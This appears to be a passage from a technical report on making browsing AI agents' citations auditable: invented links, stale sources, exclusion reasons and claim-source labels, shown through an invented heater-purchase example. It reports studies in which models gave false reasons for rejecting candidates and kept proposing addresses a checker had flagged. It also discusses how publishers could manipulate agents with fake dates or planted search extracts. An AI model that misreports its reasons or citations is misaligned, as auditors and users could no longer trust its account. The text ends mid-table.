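| Model | Not resolving before | Not resolving after | Dead or likely invented, detailed results | Unknown, detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
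| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 20.2% |

The headline finding is that non-resolving links fell below 1 per cent for all three models, but the detailed results give 2.4 per cent for GPT-5.1. The detailed figures are shares of all the links each model proposed, which may explain part of the gap. The unknown links also include some failures. If 11 per cent of them were dead, as in the browser check, they would add about two percentage points to the rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude. The improvement is still large, especially for GPT-5.1.

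All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones appear to do better. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Depending on the model, 94.1 to 100 per cent of the cited links opened. The failures included blocked pages, timeouts and dead addresses as well as invented ones, so invented addresses that failed to open made up at most about 6 per cent of any model's links, and the share may have been close to zero. These results can't be compared exactly with those of Rao and colleagues, who used different questions and checking software.

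Some failures would occur with any search tool. *New Study*, by the search-marketing software company Ahrefs, covered 16 million addresses. According to Search Engine Journal, 2.38 per cent of all addresses ChatGPT mentioned in that study led to error pages, compared with 0.84 per cent of Google's top results.

### Taking addresses from the fetch record

The simplest protection against invented links is to stop the model from writing addresses. Every address in the answer and the receipt should come from the fetch record. Rao and colleagues propose a similar restriction, under which a system can output only the addresses of pages it visited.

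The model can cite pages by key, as in the open-source library described earlier. When the answer is complete, the harness replaces each key, such as P2, with the final address from the fetch record. If a key does not exist or belongs to a failed fetch, such as P9, the harness removes it and marks the sentence as having no source. It also removes any address the model wrote itself.

A checking tool such as *urlhealth* is weaker protection than a harness that inserts the addresses itself, because the model has to act on the tool's results. When Rao and colleagues gave the tool to a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, it called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged. Forty-eight invented addresses remained after up to 14 rounds of correction.

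Search results cannot safely replace the fetch record, because a search result shows only that an index listed the page at some point. In the ExpertQA set, 8.2 per cent of the addresses did not resolve, even though the researchers took them from the output of the search tools rather than from the models' answers. The answer can link to a result that the agent never opened, but the receipt should mark that result as found and not fetched.

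The harness should also follow redirects during the run and record the address where they end. In a July 2025 example from Google's *URL context* guide for developers, the field for the retrieved address contains what looks like a temporary redirect on a Google server instead of the publisher's address. If that redirect stops working, the reader cannot tell which page it led to.

Taking addresses from the record also reveals sources that the answer leaves out. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and traced a "non-trivial fraction" of claims to search results that the answers did not cite. In the heater run, the forum thread P5 would appear in the fetch record but not among the answer's links.

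## Checking whether a source is still current

A stale source is a genuine source whose content no longer applies. For example, the heater may no longer cost the 79 euros that the agent read on P2 by the time the user reaches the shop. An agent can load a stale source, quote it accurately and still give bad advice. To detect this, an auditor needs several dates for each page and a record of the checks the agent made.

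### Five dates for one page

The table uses P4, the independent test, with invented dates.

| Date | Example for P4 | Where it comes from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Testers measured the heater in January 2025 | A sentence on the page | Many pages leave it out |
| Publication | The test appeared in March 2025 | A labelled field in the page's code, or a search result | Publishers put new dates on old texts, and some search results give the date of indexing |
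| Last modification | The page changed in October 2026 | The Last-Modified response header, or an "updated" line | A new advert or layout can count as a change |
| Fetch | 3 December 2026, 09:16 UTC | The harness's clock | A fetch tool may return an older stored copy |
| User's action | The user buys the heater on 10 December | Usually nobody records it | It comes after the agent has finished |

An agent that mistook the October date for the date of the test would treat measurements from January 2025 as nearly new. The receipt should therefore store each date separately and record where it came from. If a page has no date, as with the affiliate list P8, the field should stay empty. Filling it with the date a search engine indexed the page could make a five-year-old list look recent.

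Even the fetch time can mislead if a provider's tool returns a stored copy. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put several secret codes on test pages and asked AI search services for them one at a time. If a service gave a later code correctly without a new request reaching the researchers' server, it had reused a stored copy of the page.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused stored copies of web pages across users' accounts. They also largely ignored Cache-Control, the header in which a site specifies how long others may reuse a copy. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for 30 minutes to a day or more, without showing the copy's age. The services also stored errors, so an agent could receive an error for P9 after the site had repaired the page.

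### How quickly a price goes out of date

Suppose the heater's price changes once every ten days on average, and a change is equally likely at any moment. The chance of at least one change within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−t/10).

| Age of the price | Chance that it has changed |
|---|---|
| 9 hours | 4% |
| 12 hours | 5% |
| 33 hours | 13% |
| 7 days | 50% |

A user who buys the heater at 18:14 on the day of the search relies on a nine-hour-old price, which has a 4 per cent chance of having changed. If she waits until 10 December, the chance is 50 per cent. If the fetch tool had returned a day-old copy, the price would be 33 hours old at 18:14, and the chance would be 13 per cent instead of 4.

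An operator can also use the formula in reverse to set a maximum age. To keep the chance of a change to 5 per cent or less, the agent has to reload the page within about 12 hours.

The constant rate is a simplification, since shops change many prices at the start and end of sales. If P2 lists 6 December as the end of an offer, that date is a better guide to when the price will change than any average rate. The recommendation can also still hold after a price change. For example, a rise from 79 to 84 euros leaves the heater under the user's limit.

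### Outdated documents that overturn correct answers

Reading an old page can make a model's answer worse than if it had read nothing. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 verified reversals, in which a once-correct answer became wrong, with 87 from medicine, 100 from law, 60 from software and 70 from platform policy. For each reversal, the researchers used dated official sources to prepare a question, a document supporting the current answer and a document supporting the old one. Despite the term "poisoning", the old documents are genuine and were not planted to deceive an agent.

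The poisoning rate covers only the questions that a model answers correctly without a document. It is the share of those questions that the model no longer answers correctly after reading the outdated document. Two small models produced these rates on medical questions:

| How the researchers presented the outdated document | Llama-3.1-8B, 53 questions | Qwen2.5-7B, 51 questions |
|---|---|---|
| With its year and no instruction | 30% | 37% |
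| With the label "most current" | 34% | 61% |
| With its year and an instruction to follow it | 66% | 75% |

The instruction required the models to follow the document even if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, so the rates of 66 and 75 per cent partly measure instruction-following. The neutral condition in the first row is closer to ordinary browsing. Even there, each model received one outdated document and nothing newer, whereas a browsing agent would often find several pages.

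Larger models were not reliably safer. With the instruction, the outdated document made 91 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's correct medical answers wrong. In a separate test of GPT-5.5, outdated content had the same effect on 74 of 83 correct medical answers but only 2 of 18 correct software answers. Supplying the current document instead did not make any correct medical answer wrong, so the old content caused the errors.

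### Publication dates and validity intervals

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether models can tell from dates that a document has stopped applying. They chose 50 reversals for which official sources showed when the old advice ended. Each model saw the same document, question and answer options twice, once with a stated date before the advice ended and once with a stated date after.

The applicability gap is how often a model gives the old answer while the document is valid, minus how often it does so after the document has expired, with both measured as shares of its answers. A model that always switches at the right time scores 1, and one that ignores the date scores 0.

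| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With an explicit end of validity, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly on all 50 items, and Llama-3.1-70B on 47 or 50, depending on the format. With dates alone, Qwen switched on six items and Llama on seven.

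Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models do not reliably infer from ordinary dates whether evidence still applies. But a document's date and today's date don't show when the advice changed, so a model could switch correctly only if it already had information about the change. An explicit end date provides that information, so the model only has to compare two dates. The test shows that large models can use an end date, but it doesn't show how an agent would find one.

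The models' own judgement is a poor substitute for checking. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B to label the 87 outdated medical recommendations, it labelled 76 as uncertain, 10 as current and only 1 as superseded. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated recommendations as superseded, but it also labelled 39 of the 87 current ones that way.

Sorting pages by date helps somewhat. Ahmed and colleagues built a re-ranker, software that reorders search results before the model reads them. It scored each document on relevance and recency, with a small bonus for wording about replacement. For every question, the collection held one current and two outdated documents. With accurate dates, the re-ranker reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points across two models in law and medicine, but poisoning remained at 53 to 61 per cent. The gain nearly vanished when the documents had no dates, and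 with incorrect dates the re-ranker never selected the current document.

A receipt should record a validity interval for each source, with a start, an end and the evidence for each. The evidence for an end could be a sentence on the page, such as "offer ends 6 December", or a later document that replaces the first. If the agent finds neither, it should leave the end blank to show that it is unknown. The harness should also pass any known end date to the model before it answers, because a date recorded only in the receipt cannot stop the model from relying on an outdated source.

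### Remembered results and conflicting versions

An agent with a memory can reuse results from earlier runs, such as a heater price it saved in October, which may be out of date. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured this risk with 892 real facts that changed over time, including athletes' teams and heads of government. The memory stored each version as a separate statement, and the final test used 468 of the facts. An ordinary similarity search put an outdated version first for 53 per cent of the questions. A cyclist's old and new "plays for" statements, for example, match a question about his team almost equally well.

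Sorting the two closest matches by date put the current version first for 92.5 per cent of questions, but the old versions remained among the five statements the answering model read. The next table shows how often two models then answered correctly.

| Treatment of the memory | qwen2.5:14b, no years shown | glm-4.6, no years shown | qwen2.5:14b, years shown | glm-4.6, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
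| None | 56% | 61% | 96% | 96% |
| Sort the closest matches by date | 33% | 68% | 96% | 94% |
| Overwrite old versions | 98% | 97% | 98% | 97% |

Showing the year beside each statement was almost as effective as overwriting. This is compatible with the 50-item test, because Murshed's models were usually given both versions and could pick the later one, while the models in the 50-item test were given a single document with no sign that a newer one existed. Dates help a model choose between versions it already has, but it still needs to search for newer ones.

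An auditor needs old versions of stored information to explain old recommendations, so an auditable agent's memory should mark them as expired instead of overwriting them. The retrieval software must then use those marks. Murshed found that Graphiti, an existing memory system, correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks. That search returned the current fact first for 35 per cent of questions, compared with 83 per cent when the search put valid facts first.

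A rule that always prefers the newest page fails on the open web, where a recent page may answer a slightly different question. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested this with 144 questions and fixed sets of pages. The results for GPT-5.4-mini were:

| Pages given to the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
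| Only the correct evidence | 70.8% |
| Correct evidence and outdated pages | 64.6% |
| The same, plus pages on similar but different questions | 55.6% |
| The same, plus old pages with new dates and invented claims | 43.1% |
| The same, with the sites' addresses hidden | 34.0% |

The researchers kept the number of misleading pages about the same, so the pages' content probably explains most of the decline. Outdated pages alone did fairly little damage when the current evidence was also present. A page of US figures that looks like an update to worldwide figures is harder to reject because it may really be newer. In another test, swapping the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing their text reduced accuracy by 7.3 percentage points.

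Hu, Singh and colleagues found that, on the live web, the two strongest systems, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed mainly after retrieval. Conflicting pages often misled them even when they already had the evidence they needed. A receipt that lists a current page therefore does not show that the answer followed it.

### Changes the agent never looks for

Sometimes an agent has no conflicting page because it never searched for one. *BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) gives the example of a trip to Normandy. When asked whether the Bayeux Tapestry Museum was open, Gemini 3.1 Pro found that it was closed until October 2027. But the model recommended a visit when the request was for an itinerary and didn't mention the museum.

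The researchers built a test from 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026, after the reported end of the models' training data. They paired direct questions, such as whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare was alive, with indirect requests, such as one for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword. They kept an indirect request only if the model, without search, recommended the person in all three of its answers. If the model left the person out once it could search, it had probably discovered the change.

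Across eight models, accuracy on direct questions about deaths was at least 96.5 per cent in nearly every configuration at high reasoning effort. With the providers' own search tools, the median drop from direct to indirect accuracy was:

| Type of change | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 40.5 points | 27.5 points |
| Departures from office | 18.7 points | 15.0 points |

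The test contains only requests where the model's first choice had become wrong, so these are not error rates for ordinary requests. They do show that an agent's ability to find a change is a poor guide to whether it will look for one. Phukan and colleagues read the searches of models that used a common search tool. In 13 of 15 configurations, at least 75 per cent of the failures about deaths involved no search that could have revealed the death. More reasoning helped mainly by prompting such searches, and GPT-5.4 improved from 35.5 to 94.5 per cent with that tool.

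An auditor can detect this kind of failure from the query list, even though the receipt contains no stale page. In the heater run, the fetch of the recall register P3 shows that the agent checked for recalls. If P3 were missing, the auditor could see that the agent had not. An operator can make omissions easier to spot by listing the checks that each type of recommendation requires.

### A checking procedure by kind of fact

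The first step is to set a maximum age for each kind of fact. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) provides a useful scale of twelve classes, from answers likely to change within an hour to answers that should never change. The rate of change varied with circumstances for 1,121 of the paper's 4,031 questions. For instance, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games but doesn't change between them. Heater prices might similarly need a shorter maximum age during a sale.

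An operator should write these limits into the harness instead of asking the model to estimate them each time. When given no examples, the six open models that Piryani and colleagues tested chose the same class as the reference label for only 29 to 40 per cent of questions. Another model produced the reference labels, though human annotators agreed with 76 per cent of a sample.

The limits below are proposals for the heater and two other kinds of fact.

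| Kind of fact | Maximum age | Replacing document to look for | When to fetch again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price or stock (P2) | 12 hours | The shop's live page | Before purchase |
| Recall status (P3) | 1 day | A new notice for the model | Before purchase |
| Specification (P1) | 6 months | A revised data sheet | Before purchase, if it decides the choice |
| Test result (P4) | 2 years | A newer test or a correction | Before recommending the product |
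| Law or official guidance | 1 month | An amendment or withdrawal | Before acting on it |
| Past event | No limit | A correction | Not normally needed |

The time limit for prices, recalls, specifications and guidance starts when someone last saw the source in force, while the limit for the test starts on the date of the measurements. Recalls are rare, but they have a short limit because a single one would make the recommendation dangerous. Phukan and colleagues make the same argument about deaths, and advise weighing how likely a fact is to have changed against how much the answer depends on it.

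The second step is to search for a document that replaces the source. The agent searches for the heater's model number with "recall", "revised" or "successor", and records the queries in the receipt even if they find nothing. It also has to check that a newer page covers the same product, country and conditions before treating it as a replacement.

The third step is to load the page again before a purchase or other consequential action. A harness that fetches pages itself can send a conditional request, and the server returns a 304 status if the page has not changed since the last fetch. If the server sends a new copy, the harness compares the relevant passage as well as the content hash. With a provider's tool, the second fetch may return the same stored copy as the first. The services that Chen and colleagues tested treated addresses with different tags at the end as different pages, so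 adding an unused tag might force a new fetch on sites that ignore such tags.

The last step is to record the source as current, expired or unknown. A source is current if the agent has found no replacement and the information is within both its maximum age and any stated end date. It is expired if it is no longer valid or another document has replaced it. Everything else is unknown, including undated pages, pages that no longer load, and pages past their maximum age that the agent has not checked again. An old page may still be correct, so age alone does not make it expired.

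The third value matters because having only two would force a guess. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) describes a search system that sets an expiry boundary for each query and compares it with the date of a document's content. The system classifies documents as applicable or expired, and neither label fits the undated page P8. The paper describes the method as an approximation.

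For P2, the harness would add this entry to the receipt:

```json
{
  "source": "P2",
  "validity": {
    "observed": {
      "checked_at": "2026-12-03T09:14:00Z",
      "copy_age_seconds": 0
    },
    "model_reported": {
      "valid_until": null
    },
    "computed": {
      "status": "current",
      "check_again_after": "2026-12-03T21:14:00Z",
      "rule": "price, maximum age 12 hours"
    }
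  }
}
```

The null value means the model found no end date on the page. At 18:14 on 3 December, the price still counts as current. By 10 December its status is unknown, so the agent has to load the page again before the user buys the heater. The harness should add the result of that second load as a new entry and keep the old one, which shows the information the agent had when it made the recommendation.

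## Recording what role each source played and why others were left out

A page can be current and accurate but still be poor evidence for a particular claim. For example, the maker's page P1 is a good source for the heater's power but a poor one for its safety. The receipt should therefore record how the agent used each page to support each claim, and why it left the other pages out.

### Role, control and interest

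A source role is what a source did for one claim in the recommendation. Five roles are enough for most recommendations.

| Role | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Settles the fact | The agent relies on this page to decide whether the claim is true |
| Corroborates | The page agrees with the source that settles the fact |
| Contradicts | The page disagrees with the claim |
| Gives background | The page helps the agent understand the question but doesn't bear on the claim |
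| Supplies opinion | The page reports someone's view or experience |

Two other attributes describe the page itself. Control is who can change its content, and interest is what the publisher gains if readers believe it. The details below are invented.

| Page | Role | Control | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, specification | Settles the power (1,500 watts); contradicts the noise claim by stating 36 decibels | The maker | Sells the heater |
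| P2, price page | Settles the price | The retailer | Sells the heater |
| P3, recall register | Settles whether there is a recall | The regulator | Gains nothing from a sale |
| P4, independent test | Settles the noise (42 decibels); corroborates the power | The test magazine | Sells subscriptions |
| P5, forum thread | Supplies opinion on sleeping beside the heater | Anyone with an account | Forum earns from adverts; posters' interests unknown |

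A single reliability score would hide these differences. The retailer profits from the sale, yet its page is the best evidence of its own price. The forum has no stake in this heater, but a competitor or the maker could post there, and user-written pages often rank high in search results.

A source's role should be recorded separately for each claim it is used to support. P1 can settle the heater's power rating because the maker decides that rating, and the test in P4 agrees with it. If P1 also called the heater "safe for unattended use", that would not settle whether it is safe, because the maker has an obvious reason to say so whether or not it is true. P3 can settle only the narrower claim that the regulator had listed no recall by 3 December.

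In the short receipt for P2, the role was the phrase "settles the price". For a page with several roles, the receipt should list each one with its claim number. In this entry, C2 is the claim about power and C4 the claim about noise:

```json
{
  "source": "P1",
  "computed": {
    "control": "maker",
    "interest": "sells the product"
  },
  "model_reported": {
    "roles": [
      { "claim": "C2", "role": "settles" },
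      { "claim": "C4", "role": "contradicts" }
    ]
  }
}
```

A rule can fill in the control and interest fields from the operator's list of known sites. For other sites, the model has to judge, so the entry moves to the model-reported group.

### Where sources drop out

Most sources that a search returns never reach the answer. The heater's 30 results divide as follows:

| Stage | Pages |
|---|---|
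| Returned but not opened | 21 results |
| Tried but failed to load | P9 |
| Opened but not used | P6, P7, P8 |
| Used but not cited | P5 |
| Used and cited | P1, P2, P3, P4 |

Some tools record less. Auxy, a tool described by the vendor Dejan, labels a retrieved source "selected" if the answer cites it and "unselected" if not. The forum thread that shaped the answer and the affiliate page that the agent rejected would both be "unselected".

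Even "returned but not opened" can be misleading, because the model has already read the title and extract in the search results. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) measured how often a model answers from those extracts alone. The researchers collected 225 facts that had changed since the models' training, such as athletes' clubs and companies' senior officers. They then asked GPT-5.6 Luna about these facts, giving it OpenAI's own search tool. Luna searched every time but opened no page in 53.6 per cent of cases. In one of these cases, the search returned 18 results, and Luna cited an old article on PayPal's site and wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss was head of the company, although his successor had taken over five months earlier.

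The researchers also gave Luna and six open-weight model configurations an identical list of ten results for each fact. The pooled error rates depended on how far the models had read:

| What the model did | Outdated answers | Answers with a citation that contradicts them |
|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Opened a page but did not cite it | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Opened a page and cited it | 1.3% | 2.3% |

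The table alone can't show that skipping the page caused the errors, since models may open pages more often for some kinds of question. A further test on 50 sports claims is better evidence. When gemma-4-31b had to find the relevant page in the search results, it accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims, all without opening a page. When the researchers put the page directly in its input, it accepted none. The smaller qwen3-8b still made 8 errors in 49 when given the page, down from 16, so having the full text was not always enough.

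These failures are a minority, as the models answered 86 to 95 per cent of plain questions correctly with search. Luna is the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models, so the others may read more. The search software also seems to matter, because Luna skipped the pages in only 9.9 per cent of cases with the researchers' harness.

A receipt should mark the cited pages that the agent never opened. It should also keep the extract from every search result, because that may be all the model read of a page.

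### Losses before and after reading

An agent that opens pages can still read a one-sided selection, because what it reads first affects what it looks for next. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, tested this with 200 medical questions and a fixed set of studies for each. They scored every study from −1 to 1 by which side it supported, then listed the studies with either supporting or opposing evidence first. The average score of the studies that two small models read differed by 0.24 between the two orders. The resulting reports could therefore give a wrong overall picture even if every citation in them was correct.

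Xiao and colleagues reduced that difference to 0.15 with a statistical correction. The correction needs a record of how likely the agent was to select each document, which an ordinary harness may not have. A list of the 21 unopened heater results is much easier to keep, and an auditor can use it to see whether the agent skipped, say, three critical reviews.

Agents also leave out evidence they have found. *APTInvestBench* (2026) tests models on investigating cyberattacks. It reports that 20.0 per cent of the attack steps under examination had supporting evidence that GPT-6 Astra never gathered. For another 22.4 per cent, the model gathered the evidence but did not cite it. The tasks involve security logs instead of web pages, but failing to gather evidence and failing to cite it would need different fixes in a browsing agent too.

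Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch-Slice*, separate the two in a formula:

P(correct) = P(retrieved) × P(used | retrieved)

If an agent finds the right evidence 90 per cent of the time and uses it properly in 70 per cent of those cases, it is right 63 per cent of the time. Perfect search would raise that only to 70 per cent. This calculation leaves out correct answers from memory. In the tests by Walters and colleagues, Luna answered 24 of 103 questions correctly without search.

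*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the best figures on uncited sources in commercial systems, based on about 14,000 answers from spring 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models logged a median of ten pages and cited a median of five. For OpenAI's GPT-4o models both medians were two, but 7 per cent of their citations did not appear in the search logs, and Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trimmed the logs. The paper treats every logged page as one the model consumed, which probably overstates use because it counts pages the model ignored together with pages like P5.

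### A fixed list of exclusion reasons

Leaving out poor evidence is a large part of an agent's work. *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026) found that the advantage of deep research systems over simpler retrieval systems came more from avoiding irrelevant evidence than from finding more relevant evidence. If the exclusion reasons in a receipt come from a fixed list, an auditor can count and compare them across thousands of runs.

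| Exclusion reason | Evidence to record | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | The page it repeats | Rule |
| Out of date | The end date or the replacing document | Rule |
| Undated | Where the harness looked for a date | Rule |
| Failed to load | The status code or error | Rule |
| Conflict of interest | What the publisher gains, and which claim that affects | Rule or model |
| Off topic | The part of the request the page doesn't address | Model |
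| Contradicted by better evidence | The other page and its passage | Model |

The agent should give "out of date" as the reason for rejecting a source only when the source's status is expired. "Undated" is a good reason to reject a page about prices but a poor reason to reject a page about a past event.

The four pages that the heater agent tried but did not use would have these entries:

| Page | Reason | Evidence | Writer |
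|---|---|---|---|
| P6, press release | Conflict of interest | The maker praises the heater's quietness, which P4 measured | Model |
| P7, another copy | Duplicate | Its text matches P6 | Rule |
| P8, affiliate list | Undated | No date in the page's code, headers or text | Rule |
| P9 | Failed to load | The connection timed out | Rule |

The maker also wrote P1, but a conflict of interest excludes a page only from the claims the conflict affects, so the agent could still use P1 for the power rating it needed. There is a second reason to exclude P8, because its publisher earns a commission. The receipt should record both reasons, and a fixed order should determine which is the main one. Otherwise, the same page could count as "undated" in one run and "conflict of interest" in the next.

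Duplicates can affect an answer even if the agent later rejects them. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites the DeepHalluBench test, in which agents favoured evidence they met early or repeatedly. A harness can avoid this by comparing P7 with P6 before it passes the text to the model. Two sites may surround the same press release with different text, so the comparison must measure similarity as well as check for identical hashes.

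### What carries over from PRISMA 2020

Medical researchers have a long-established way of reporting exclusions. A systematic review uses explicit methods to gather the studies on a defined question. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) lists 27 items that such a review should report, including its inclusion criteria, its full search terms and the number of documents remaining at each stage, which reviewers usually show in a flow diagram.

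The first column of figures below comes from *Hyperbaric Oxygen Therapy and Female Infertility*, a small medical review. The second column shows the same stages for the heater.

| Stage | Medical review | Heater |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 76 | 30 |
| Removed before screening | 17 | 0 |
| Rejected from the title, abstract or extract | 44 | 21 |
| Full text sought | 15 | 9 |
| Could not be obtained | 4 | 1 |
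| Read and excluded | 9 | 3 |
| Included | 2 | 5 |

The medical review also gives reasons for its nine late exclusions, five of which were animal studies. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, the companion guide, calls for the main reasons at this stage and a list of studies that might appear to qualify but did not. For the heater, this means naming P6, P7 and P8 but only counting the 21 unopened results. The guide also calls for separate counts of exclusions by people and by automated tools, much as a receipt separates rules from the model's judgement.

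Rethlefsen and Page (2022), in *PRISMA 2020 and PRISMA-S*, explain that "not retrieved" covers any document the reviewers could not get, including one behind a broken link, so P9 belongs in that category. They also explain that reviewers count studies and reports separately because one study may appear in two reports. Similarly, P6 and P7 are two pages with one origin.

Other parts of PRISMA are harder to apply to browsing agents. Reviewers state their criteria and report how many people screened each document and whether they worked independently. In a browsing agent, one model often makes every judgement, using criteria it forms as it reads. An operator can set some criteria in advance, such as a maximum age for sources, but probably can't define "off topic" for every request.

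Complete counts also don't make the exclusions correct. Page and colleagues warn against using PRISMA to judge how well researchers conducted a review. But a harness should at least keep the counts better than people do. *PRISMA2020*, an article about software for drawing the diagrams, cites an assessment in which only half of the reviews had a flow diagram, and the quality was generally low.

### Whether a model's reasons are real

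One objection to recording exclusion reasons is that the model may invent them after making the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) offers a practical test of faithfulness, which a plausible explanation can fail. The tester changes one factor in the input, then checks whether the explanation mentions that factor if the change altered the decision and omits it if not.

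Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran a related experiment in which small open models chose between candidates with short profiles, then said which one they had ruled out and what was missing from its profile. In a pilot, models gave such a reason for 72.5 per cent of questions when asked and 20.8 per cent when not. About 32 per cent of the specific reasons were false, because the "missing" fact was in the profile.

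Rastogi then added a sentence that supplied a fact that really was missing and asked again. In 25 of about 380 cases in one group, this sentence switched the choice to the rejected candidate and an irrelevant sentence did not. The reverse happened in 7 cases. The stated reasons therefore seem to have had some effect, though the difference was not statistically significant in a second group of models. Most choices did not change. Adding the missing date changed the choice in 59 of 594 questions about the order of dates. The rejected candidate may have had other faults, so this does not prove that the reasons given in the unchanged cases were invented. Rastogi leaves open whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions.

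Larger models also give explanations that sound better than their judgement is. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on guessing authors' ages. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations of its mistakes but had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence in blind tests.

Some evidence suggests that a model's explanations do help predict its behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how well predictor models could guess another model's behavior with and without that model's explanations. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong guesses. A model's reasons are therefore worth keeping, as long as the receipt marks them as the model's own account.

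In the heater receipt, three of the four reasons come from rules that an auditor can rerun. For P6, she can at least check whether the reason is true of the page just by reading the snapshot, which would catch errors like those in Rastogi's 32 per cent. She would need further runs to find out whether the reason affected the choice.

Asking for reasons can also change the recommendation. In a housing-policy experiment, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that asking models for a rationale before the answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of their main choices. Before adding a request for reasons, an operator should therefore compare recommendations with and without it, and use the same procedure in every run.

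### Whether published reasons help manipulators

The other objection is that manipulators can learn from exclusion reasons what to avoid. If P8's publisher learns that the agent rejected the page for having no date, the publisher can add a false one. Publishers have a commercial motive to do this. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that every page ChatGPT cited in the study's data came from ChatGPT's own search, and notes that publishers cannot observe this retrieval. Giving a reason for each excluded page would reveal part of how it works.

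Walters and colleagues faced a similar problem, because models repeat search extracts without opening the page, and a manipulator could plant false statements in those extracts. They published only overall failure rates and released no tools for manipulating extracts. An operator could likewise publish the list of reasons for leaving sources out, with the total for each, and give the page-level entries to auditors.

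Secrecy offers limited protection, though, because a manipulator can alter a page, query the agent and see whether it cites the new version. Secrecy also prevents an honest publisher from correcting a mistaken exclusion. The risk of manipulation depends on the reason for exclusion. The simplest way to avoid "failed to load" is to repair the page, which helps everyone, and an auditor can check a suspicious date against archive copies. "Duplicate" and "conflict of interest" are easier to evade, by rewording a press release or disguising affiliate links, so the exact tests for those two are the most worth withholding.

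## Linking claims to sources and stating confidence

A source role shows how the agent used a page for a claim, but an auditor must also check whether the page justifies the wording the user read. To do that, she needs the answer split into separate claims, each shown beside its source passage.

### Splitting the answer and labelling the links

Suppose the heater agent's full answer reads:

> I recommend this heater for your bedroom. It costs 79 euros and has a power of 1,500 watts. It has never been recalled. Its noise level is 42 decibels, and some owners sleep with it running.

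The software splits a sentence wherever one part could be true and another false, so the second sentence contains two claims. It can skip sentences that don't need evidence. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, requires a citation for numbers, comparisons, attributions and other concrete facts. It exempts introductions, transitions and summaries of claims that already have citations.

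The first sentence is a conclusion from the other claims, and no web page can confirm it. *Pramana* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that exchange claims, treats inferences as a separate type from measurements and citations. Software can check a measurement or citation directly against its source, but an inference may need a model as judge. Instead of a web page, the receipt should list the claims that the recommendation depends on.

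Some answers put one link at the end of a paragraph without showing which claims it covers. The parser that Onweller and colleagues built applies such a link to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage. This can attach a page to claims it wasn't cited for. A harness can avoid this ambiguity by making the model put a source key after every claim.

Each link between a claim and a page then gets one of four labels. In the heater answer, six links lead to four pages:

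| Claim | Cited page | Relevant content of the page | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: It costs 79 euros | P2 | "Price: 79.00 EUR" | Supported |
| C2: Its power is 1,500 watts | P1 | 1,500 watts | Supported |
| C3: It has never been recalled | P3 | No recall listed on 3 December | Partly supported |
| C4: Its noise level is 42 decibels | P4 | 42 decibels at full power | Supported |
| C4 | P1 | 36 decibels at full power | Contradicted |
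| C5: Some owners sleep with it running | P4 | Nothing about owners | Unsupported |

C3 is only partly supported because "never" goes further than the register can settle.

*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, instructs its checking model not to treat figures measured under different conditions as contradictory. If P1's 36 decibels applied only to the lowest setting, the label for that link would therefore be "unsupported". A page that failed to load doesn't contradict anything either. *CompareDR* has a separate label for insufficient material, and a receipt needs one too, because "unsupported" would suggest that somebody had read the page.

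*CompareDR* also calls for two verdicts on each claim, one based only on the cited pages and one based on all the evidence. The verdicts differ for C5, a sound claim with the wrong citation, because the cited page P4 doesn't support it but the uncited forum thread P5 does.

### Citation accuracy and thoroughness

Citation accuracy is the share of citations that support their claims. Three of the six citations in the heater answer fully support their claims, so its accuracy is 50 per cent.

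Citation thoroughness is the share of the available support that the answer cites. Among the five pages the agent used, there are five cases of a page fully supporting a claim:

| Claim | Supporting pages | Cited |
|---|---|---|
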